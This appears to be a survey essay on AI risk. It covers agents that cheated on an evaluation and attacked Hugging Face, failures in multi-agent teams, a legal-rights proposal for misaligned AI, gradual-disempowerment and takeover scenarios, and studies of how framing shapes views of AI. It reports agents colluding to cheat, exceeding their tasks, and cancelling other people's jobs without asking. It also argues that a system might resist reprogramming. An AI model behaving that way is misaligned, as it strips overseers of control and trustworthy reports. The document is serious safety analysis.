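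Cooperation toward a goal nobody intended best describes the agents' behavior. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit particular flaws, and the agents were trying to get passing marks. As more agents joined, many also tried to help the group cheat, even when this meant failing their own task. An individual desire for a high score can't explain that. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents. The habit may have come from that training, but nobody has tested this.

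Under this explanation, the agents were just as dangerous to Hugging Face, which had to defend itself as it would against any intruder, but the explanation does affect what OpenAI should change. Guards and better isolation would help under every account. If the agents were misdirected and not rebellious, it would also help to remove impossible tasks, give agents an easy way to report trouble, and train them not to take orders from strangers. Researchers could test this explanation by rerunning the experiment with a reporting channel that leads to a human. Misdirected agents should use it fairly often, while agents that were hiding from people would avoid it.

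### Teams in which nobody is responsible

The July agents went far beyond their assigned work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem in ordinary teams, whose members kept so closely to their own jobs that none took responsibility for the overall result.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95 per cent of cases and costs at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between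 catching enough cases and staying within the budget.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models they tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But greater capability did not reliably predict a larger gap. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

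The researchers blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it if they did notice. A statistical analysis suggests these three differences account for 84 per cent of the gap. The explanation fit the news task less well, because the same behaviour appeared there but consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. Another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour, so the measurements share a weakness with METR's.

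Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, helped more. Results were best when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This ordinary solution requires no view about whether any agent is hostile. Simply telling agents to stay within their assignments could prevent another July but make the sepsis program worse, because a team also needs someone who will exceed a narrow job description for the right reason.

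### One agent each, or one for everyone

The agents in those teams all had the same employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people who share a scarce resource. It compared a separate agent for each person with one coordinator for everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings.

In one setting, between four and 16 researchers share a budget for running AI jobs overnight. With Anthropic's Opus 5, teams of agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, against 64 per cent for a coordinator. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7 per cent. Larger teams were also more passive. With Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents took any action in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of 16. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen often cancelled or shrank other people's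 jobs without asking. Groups in which this happened usually scored higher, so a measure of total output would have rewarded it.

Communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, Opus 5 agents had an 81 per cent success rate in booking urgent patients when they could not message one another, and 70 per cent when they could. In a third setting, personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips. One person in each group had a special request, such as eating early because of a medicine, and a coordinator honoured it about twice as often as a team did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. In reruns of failed cases, 73 per cent succeeded when Opus 5 agents had to read their messages before ordering, compared with 46 per cent when nothing was changed.

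These agents were working for the people they represented, and the group still did badly. Replacing any one agent would not necessarily have helped, so this is a structural risk on a very small scale. The effective remedy varied with the setting. A team lead rescued the smaller groups sharing a budget but did not help the personal assistants, while firmer instructions about booking raised Opus 5's success at the clinic to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent.

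Often no coordinator is available. Competing retailers could not easily hand all their purchasing to one system, and the law might treat it as collusion if they did. People may also lie to a shared assistant. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people with different preferences and finds that well-known impossibility results about voting apply to it. Someone who wants more of a shared budget has a reason to exaggerate how urgent their work is, and a machine that learns from everyone's behaviour will learn from the exaggeration too. The paper suggests arranging the game so that people who mislead the machine get worse results for themselves while they do it.

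### Paying misaligned systems to cooperate

Assistance games are meant to give a machine the right goal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein ask how people could live with capable machines that have the wrong one. They propose that the law should let such machines make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their proposal is about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that are at least as capable as people and can carry out long plans by themselves. They don't assume that these systems would be conscious, and point out that corporations already have the same rights.

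Salib and Goldstein consider a company that owns a partly aligned AI system. If the system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system can't achieve its goals if the company reprograms it, so it has a reason to resist. The company knows this and has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

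Threatening the system with punishment would not help, they argue, because it already expects the worst. Promising not to switch it off would not help much either, since people could break the promise later, and a right not to be switched off would benefit the system only at people's expense. Trade would benefit both sides. For example, people might offer computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy the other side, because nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce many small bargains, which together give both sides something to lose.

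The argument depends on how much trade with people is worth to the system. Suppose a successful attack would bring a one-time gain of 10, trade is worth 2 a year, and the system values each year at 90 per cent of the one before. Peace is then worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 and so on, for a total of 20, so attacking would be a mistake. If people have less to offer and trade is worth only 0.5 a year, peace is worth 5 and the system does better by attacking.

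Salib and Goldstein therefore need people to remain useful trading partners. They appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one and spending the time on surgery. But the principle implies only that some trade is worthwhile, and wages could fall below what people need to live on. It also assumes that the stronger party can't take what the weaker one owns.

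Letting AI systems own property creates a danger of its own, because a misaligned system can use it to buy computers, hire people and pay for lawyers. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which sympathises with the proposal, concedes that responding to signs of misalignment by granting legal rights appears risky. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still happen. They see these rights as a foundation for legal duties, since a system that owns something can be fined.

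The proposal would do nothing about ChatGPT's flattery or the sepsis teams, because no system in those cases was bargaining. It doesn't fit the July agents well either. Most of them helped one another without asking for anything in return, and an agent with a few hours left to run has little reason to care about future trade. The proposal is meant for a machine that has lasting goals and bargains as a company does. Such a machine might keep every contract it signed, and people could still end up owning less of the economy each year.

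## Gradual disempowerment

Samuel Butler, E. M. Forster and Jack Williamson imagined people losing control to machines that never attacked them. Since 2019 several AI safety researchers have tried to explain how ordinary incentives, such as the wish to cut costs or keep up with a rival, could have the same result.

### Christiano's two failures

In his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, described two failures that he thought were more realistic than the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

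The first comes from proxy objectives. Machine learning lets people search a huge number of strategies for ones that raise a measurable score, but it helps much less with goals that nobody can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error does little to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Similarly, trial and error can lower reported crime more easily than it can prevent crime.

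Christiano expects good results for a while, until meeting the targets no longer serves the real aims. Police forces that have to reduce complaints start hiding their failures and coercing people who complain. Investors who want to use their profits to change the world end up with advisers who only persuade them that they have. At first people notice such problems and choose better targets. Eventually choosing targets also becomes too complicated for them, and they give that job to systems that pursue measurable targets of their own. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really are getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

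Christiano's second failure involves an adversary that nobody meant to build. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence for itself has the same reason to perform well as the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such a system. He expects it to make itself useful until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. That failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. Humans might also lose control without a visible catastrophe, for example if generals found one day that their automated army ignored their orders.

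The two failures can look the same from outside. If complaints about an automated police system suddenly fall, the system may be pursuing a bad target or protecting itself from shutdown, and the statistics would be the same either way. Christiano sees no clear distinction between a system whose target has completely failed and one that never pursued it.

### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, described a risk from AI that does not require an adversary. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue regardless of who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, and the group still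 arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

Critch's main story is about what he calls the production web. Companies buy software that advises managers, and then replace the managers with it, because companies that don't are falling behind. Firms that are mostly automated, in materials, construction and utilities, trade with one another until they no longer need any outside company. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that they do harm. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

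Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up instead of dropping out. Each version ends the same way, and he concludes that competitive pressure is the cause, not any particular company or system. But he wrote all the endings himself, so the retellings illustrate his claim but don't test it. One reader, who gives the post to everyone he mentors, still objects that Critch assumes companies will always adopt the most efficient option. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can resist.

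Critch calls structural risk a closely related idea, but he pays more attention to the feedback that keeps a process going. He proposes reducing the competition itself and giving every system a strong preference against harming humanity, and he thinks both are probably necessary.

In the discussion below the post, Christiano asked why the shareholders end up with nothing if the systems are working for them. Critch answered that a board would at first meet regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it was doing what the board wanted. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the chief executive to get by with fewer of them. The chief executive might warn that it would then serve the board less well, but the board would insist. Every board would want the others to stop cutting meetings, but none could make that happen.

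Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is misaligned. The dispute is partly about the word "misaligned", since both men expect the shareholders to lose. But it also affects what researchers should work on. Christiano wanted more researchers to work on making AI systems do what people want, while Critch wanted more to study how companies and countries could agree to slow down together.

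### Why institutions serve people

The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, including David Krueger, who had objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. They published a version that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

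Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, and ask why. Part of the answer is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The rest is implicit control, which exists because these systems have always needed people to work, pay taxes, fight, and make and pass on culture, so a system that treated people too badly damaged itself. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI could remove it by offering a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, including decision-making and companionship.

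People who lose their wages also lose influence as customers, because companies make what people can pay for. Companies that keep human staff or have managers approve each decision lose business to those that don't. Institutions already reward some behavior that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees, who sometimes have scruples or get tired.

Cultures that stopped their members from working or staying alive have tended to disappear with them. If machines produce most of the news, stories and companionship, a culture that is ruinous for people can keep spreading. States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that can collect money, administer laws and put down riots without them has less reason to please its citizens. Lewis Mumford raised the same worry about automation in 1964.

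Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage to one of these systems can spread to the others through the same links people might hope to use to protect them, for example by electing a government that protects wages. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and friendlier laws then increase their profits. A public that has come to see replacement as natural is less likely to vote against it, and a state that uses AI to influence what citizens think can make it harder for them to organise. Eventually, people can't command resources or affect what happens, and may not be able to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe even if some people survive, because it would be permanent.

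*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes, among other remedies, taxing AI revenue and redistributing it, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for them. It acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's argument but doubts that oversight would achieve much. Like Gwern, he expects employers to replace people who slow the systems down.

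### A government that no longer needs wages

An invented country illustrates how the argument applies to the state. Its government collects 100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on wages. Twenty years later it collects twice as much, mostly from ten AI-run firms of equal size.

| | At the start | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 80 billion | 20 billion |
| Tax on companies | 20 billion | 180 billion |
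| Wage tax lost if half the workers strike | 40% of revenue | 5% of revenue |
| Tax lost if the largest company leaves | 1% of revenue | 9% of revenue |

At the start, a strike would cost more than the table shows, because companies without workers make no profits. Twenty years later, one firm can threaten the government with a larger loss than half the workforce can.

Suppose voters elect a party that promises to build houses and tax firms more heavily. The finance ministry's AI system correctly forecasts that two firms would move abroad, taking 36 billion of revenue with them. The firms' own AI systems are set to maximize returns, as the owners asked. Citizens ask their AI assistants about the plan and get an honest account of the forecast. The new government drops the plan. After a few elections like this, no party proposes anything similar, and the ministry gives the firms whatever land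 and electricity they request.

Someone who sees AI as a tool would look for misuse, a bad instruction or a fault, while someone who sees it as an adversary would look for deceit or disobedience. Both could clear every system while voters went on losing influence, because each system told the truth and did what its user asked. The tool framing works better if the person using it also asks who gains. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, would object to ten owners having so much power. But the owners may have no more choice than the voters, if any owner who accepted a lower return would lose the firm to a rival.

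Companies threatened to leave high-tax countries long before AI, so what is new is that workers have lost their own threat. It is uncertain how much that matters. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil don't have to bargain with taxpayers, and many oil states are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes are the important link. He thinks governments have held back mainly because people could refuse to work or rebel. If he is right, pensioners are a weak counterexample, since they live among workers whom the state still needs. It would also follow that automating the police and army would be more dangerous than automating offices.

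### Were people ever in control?

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but he was far from convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI, since developers were already copying a powerful Chinese model, DeepSeek, very cheaply. He also points out that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies hardly ever unite to exploit a law-abiding individual. He sees no reason why AI systems would unite to exploit humans either, since Chinese and American systems are unlikely to work together. He therefore thinks "checks and balances forever" much more likely.

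In Asimov's story, Susan Calvin also tells Stephen Byerley that humanity never had control. The answer is weak in both cases because people can lose influence without ever having had full control. Gilens and Page, two American political scientists, compared what the public wanted with what the government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organised interests, they concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Other researchers dispute this, partly because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions. If Gilens and Page are right, Americans have less explicit control to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and have depended more on implicit control.

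Mowshowitz replies to the point about collusion that AI systems in the scenario compete, and people give them more freedom because those who don't will lose. This can happen even if no system is misaligned, disobeys, rebels or conspires. Cowen's lone individual is safe partly because employers, shops and governments need people like that individual, so his example doesn't show what would happen if they stopped needing almost everyone at once. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, and other critics have developed it.

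### Owners, voters and truthful advisers

The researcher Tom Davidson wrote the most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose their wages and much of their power. But he argues that humans will still own the machines and receive the income, which they can have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. Human customers would also still decide what kinds of culture succeed. People harmed by AI-made entertainment would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

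Davidson finds it hardest to see how the people at the top could lose power. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI is aligned, it will tell them truthfully that they are heading for disaster. They have strong reasons to make an agreement, and because they meet repeatedly, each can punish the others for breaking it. He therefore expects extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI instead. He guesses that either is about ten times as likely as aligned systems disempowering everyone.

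He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. He also thinks the process is slow enough that people can study it as it develops and deal with it then, with help from much better AI. This argument works only while people still have the power to act on what they learn. The finance ministry in the example understood its position but lacked that power.

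Kulveit replied in the comments that legal ownership might not mean much. Britain still collects taxes in the name of His Majesty. Centuries ago the king had a large say in how much was collected and how it was spent, but now he has almost none. Property and redistribution also depend on the state, so people who live on investments need the state to keep treating them well. Another commenter added that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

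One reader pointed out that English kings did not lose power peacefully. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was then executed, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave way partly because they knew this history. On that reading, the history of the monarchy is a better model for a violent takeover followed by surrenders than for a gradual loss of power. Kulveit's example shows that an office can keep its title and income after losing its power, but it gives little reason to think that this happens without a fight.

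Kulveit also rejected the idea that a few dozen people control a large state, because he thinks such people are often closer to servants of the institution. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials will end up approving decisions they can't influence. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which the citizens and the rest of the state would resist. He doubts that customers can keep culture safe either, because culture shapes what customers want. His evidence is that people in India and Pakistan, for very little money, run anonymous accounts that influence political discussion among far richer Americans.

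Another of the paper's authors doubted that leaders would make the agreement Davidson expects. They would have to settle how to divide the benefits, and there may be no obviously fair division. Some might also prefer a deal that gave them a hundred years of wealth and power and then let their AI do as it liked. Refusing such deals becomes harder as more people accept them.

Truthful AI advisers are still a serious obstacle to the scenario, because the failures Christiano describes depend on people not understanding what is happening. But advice may not be enough for ordinary citizens. Companies and governments would have advisers running on far more computing power, and a citizen with a cheap assistant who sued a large company would probably lose. Companies can also easily share plans among their own systems, while millions of citizens want different things and have to compromise.

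Much of the disagreement again depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls a system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that systems able to carry out humanity's considered wishes would remove the problem of gradual disempowerment. Davidson thinks that even systems aligned only in Kulveit's sense would make it much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

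Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that don't seek power but divert more than 99 per cent of the value they produce to worthless aims of their own. Businesses have to use them to compete. People adopt beliefs that excuse this and buy AI that doesn't contradict them, so truthful advisers lose customers. Countries can't make a deal because each would have to let the other's AI inspect its code, and each fears that this AI would leak secrets. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because it requires systems to stay partly misaligned for years even though millions of AI researchers could be working on the problem.

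### Attempts to measure influence

Researchers need to measure people's influence to settle these questions, and they have only begun to do so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military systems, gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it. It suggests following the same institutions over time, because officers could lose control in steps too small to detect as they happen.

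*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much meaningful influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from how likely they are to lose it permanently. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so dependence on AI alone does not prove permanent disempowerment. If a city runs its water supply with AI but could go back to human operators next week, it depends on AI and has still kept its influence.

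For a single person who relies on an AI adviser, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index:

disempowerment at time *t* = value attainable without the adviser − expected value with the adviser at time *t*

The index is what a person could have achieved by their own judgement minus what they can expect with the adviser, both measured by the person's original aims. If a shop owner could have earned 100 by their own judgement and can now expect 70 with the adviser, the index is 30. If the adviser is excellent and the owner can expect 120, the index is −20, even if the owner has forgotten how to run the shop alone. The paper separately tracks what people could still secure by themselves if they ignored the advice, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. It leaves out cases where the adviser changes what the person wants, which is the main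 danger in Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture.

Sahoo applies a similar idea to governments in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which models how institutions lose the ability to act without AI. Its main setting assumes that they lose 8 per cent of this capacity each year, which would halve it in a little over eight years. Sahoo also tests rates from 3 per cent, which would halve it in about 23 years, to 15 per cent, which would take about four. The rates come from research on outsourcing and on skills that people stop using, not from governments that have adopted AI, so the model's results depend heavily on a rate that nobody has yet measured.

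*Who's in Charge?* (2026) is a large-scale study of conversations with AI assistants. It counts people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that, among other things, their beliefs about reality are inaccurate. The researchers found cases where assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users seemed to follow word for word, and cases where users treated the AI as an authority. Among conversations that users had sent feedback on, those with the potential to disempower someone became more common over time, but the researchers couldn't establish why. These findings are about individuals. A country could have many such users and still have a government that does what voters want, or it could have well-informed citizens whom the government ignores.

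### What would count against the thesis

Gradual disempowerment risks becoming a theory that any outcome confirms, since its proponents expect people to be prosperous and untroubled while it happens. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism from sociology. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, organised opposition and changes in what people think AI is for. Given how people have responded to earlier technologies, he considers it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe with almost no opposition, as they describe. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

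Christiano allowed for populist movements but expected them to be badly directed, so strikes and new laws alone would not refute the thesis. The thesis would be less plausible if such movements won lasting changes and the companies or countries that accepted them did not fall behind. For example, if several countries required human staff in hospitals or courts and kept the rule for ten years without losing much business, competition would be weaker than Critch and Kulveit suppose.

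Researchers could also test the claim about implicit control directly by repeating Gilens and Page's comparison in many countries as the share of national income that goes to wages falls. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, government decisions should follow public opinion less closely where that share falls most. If the share fell sharply and decisions followed public opinion as closely as before, votes would be maintaining the link without help from people's economic usefulness. If only the owners of AI companies kept their influence, and could still change course when they wanted to, Davidson's prediction of concentrated power would fit better.

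Reversibility is harder to observe, because a government that never tries to take a decision back won't find out whether it can. It could practise on small decisions. For example, a ministry might overrule its AI system on a random sample of them each year, have its own staff carry them out, and record how long this took, what it cost and whether anything changed.

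## Measured effects on people and on models

Jack Clark worried that calling AI a tool would mislead the public, and the lawyer Butterick worried that pictures of a robot revolt would frighten people without helping them. Both assumed that descriptions of AI change what people think of it. Researchers can test this by asking people how they picture AI, or by giving different groups different descriptions. They can run a similar test on language models, whose training text includes a lot of writing about AI.

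### How people describe AI

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the phrase "AI is like". They collected 11,790 usable answers in 12 months of surveys between May 2023 and August 2024, from a sample that closely matched the US population in age, gender, education and ethnicity. A program grouped similar answers, and the researchers combined the groups by hand into 20 kinds of metaphor.

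The two most common metaphors, a tool and a brain, each accounted for about 10 per cent of answers. Search engines made up 9 per cent, and assistants and robots 8 per cent each. Tools, search engines, computers and libraries together came to just under a third. Few people described AI as an enemy. A few in the robot group mentioned the Terminator, but the only group that was cold on average was "thief", at 0.5 per cent, and those people were mostly complaining about plagiarism and lost jobs. Others compared AI to a child, a genie, a pet or the ocean. The public therefore pictures AI in many more ways than as a tool or an adversary. But the survey asked for a metaphor for how AI *works*, which may have discouraged answers about what AI might do to people.

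Over the period, Americans moved towards seeing AI as Clark's "creature", though mostly a friendly one. The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34 per cent. The metaphors became 41 per cent warmer, while the competence they implied fell by 8 per cent. More people described AI as a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and fewer as a computer or a search engine.

People who called AI a thief trusted it less and were less willing to use it, while those who called it a god or a brain trusted it more. Age, gender, ethnicity and experience with AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The metaphors explained another 3 per cent, and their warmth, competence and human-likeness explained 6 per cent more. These are correlations, and someone who already distrusts AI may call it a thief for that reason. Cheng and colleagues warn that their data cannot show whether the metaphor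 or the attitude came first.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) examines how people who work with AI make sense of it. The researchers interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and used a computer to find the main topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identified three debates. The first, about method, is whether AI's abilities come from rules that experts write or emerge from large amounts of computing. The second, about mind, is where AI falls between a passive tool and a human-like "digital mind". The third is about morality, especially whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

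The debates about mind and speed are separate, so a person's view of what AI is need not determine what they want done about it. Sam Altman, for example, called GPT-4 a tool but still suggested licences for powerful models. Anthis and colleagues also found that people use these frames to decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society. But they conducted their interviews to develop a theory rather than test one, so the results do not show how much a frame changes anyone's decisions.

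### Changing the description

In a randomised experiment, researchers give people different descriptions at random, so a reliable difference between the groups must come from the descriptions. They often report the size of this difference as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

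*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether describing AI as a tool or as an artist changes whom people hold responsible for its work. The study followed Christie's sale of an AI-generated portrait for $432,500. About 320 people read a story about AI art that described the system either as a human artist's tool or as an artist itself. Those who read about an AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created its learning algorithm, and less to the human artist who had used it. The reported statistics imply effects of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved, the effects on the human artist and the technologist were larger, about 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations.

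Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, made a subtler change in wording. They told students that a chatbot called Dr. A.I. had recommended a dangerous cure for the common cold, after which one person died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error", and in the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The 122 students in the final sample assigned the AI almost the same responsibility in both cases, averaging 49.9 and 49.1 out of 100.

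A more detailed analysis did find an effect among students with little experience of AI, who held the AI more responsible when the wording described it as an agent. The same kind of analysis found that this wording reduced the responsibility assigned to the company, although the company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording (72 against 69). Because the direction of the effect on the company depends on the method of analysis, it needs a larger study before anyone relies on it.

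An AI's actions in a story seem to matter more than grammar. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts and varied how much of the plan was the AI's own. About 50 people read each version and rated, from 0 to 100, how much the AI and its user were to blame.

| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
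|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both, in order to gain power | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The gap between ratings of the AI and its user was large in the first case (*d* = 0.96) and close to medium in the others (0.48 and 0.44). People blamed the AI much more once it had chosen the method itself, but not measurably more when it wanted power for itself than when it was trying to do what its user had asked. Carro and Lagnado also found that when the story included a developer, people held the developer highly responsible and the user less so, while the AI's rating stayed about the same.

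People who call AI a tool do not always treat it as one. *Intelligence brings responsibility* describes an experiment in which participants held an AI assistant partly responsible for what happened, even though most of them called it a tool when researchers questioned them afterwards.

Working with an AI can also make people accept more responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which 302 people imagined that their team at a bank had discriminated against loan applicants. Those with an AI teammate rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100, and those with a human teammate at 40.8, a small effect (*d* = 0.24). By contrast, *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more when they perceive it as having a mind. In one experiment, the researchers named the AI Tony and said that it was fond of the guitar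 and could make intentional decisions. The two results are compatible if people assign responsibility to whichever partner seems to have made the decisions.

Sometimes the label has almost no effect. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a group game in which researchers told some players that one of their teammates was an AI. These players felt slightly less pressure to conform but found the group about as fair and trustworthy as the other players did.

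### Frightening messages

Experiments on threats test a different contrast, usually between a dangerous AI and a beneficial one. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 survey of a representative sample of 1,936 Americans. Some respondents read that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, others read that it "could spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both statements or neither. Some respondents also saw pictures of voice assistants, friendly robots or film villains, including a Terminator.

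People who read the hopeful sentence supported AI slightly more than those who read the frightening one (*d* = 0.17), but neither group differed reliably from people who read neither sentence. Pictures alone had no clear effect. Support was lowest, at 2.22 on a scale from 0 to 4, when the frightening sentence came with the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful one came with the voice assistants. That gap is larger than the effect of the sentences alone, but it exaggerates the effect of a typical combination because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups.

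In a separate panel survey, Brewer and co-authors found that people who followed technology news changed their support for AI over time. Watching science fiction was related to such changes only under certain conditions. These findings provide evidence about readers and viewers, which Cave and Dihal's survey of stories could not, but they are correlational, and people choose what they watch.

Critics argue that warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from harms AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about either AI's threat to human existence, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits.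 A control group read none.

The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first study they rose by 0.18 points. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second study, where people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third study. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

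These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make individual readers forget about bias or job losses. But they did not test how governments, newspapers or research funders divide their limited attention and money, which may force them to choose between two problems even if they care about both.

Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children performed best. The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a similar result from a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. These studies measured how willing people were to act, which is different from whether they believed the warning.

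### When AI learns from stories about AI

Language models learn to predict text that includes *Terminator* summaries, research on deceptive AI and forum arguments about both. A model that takes on the role of an AI assistant might therefore predict that an AI would deceive people or resist shutdown, and behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and if it happens, writing that portrays AI as an adversary could make models more likely to act like one.

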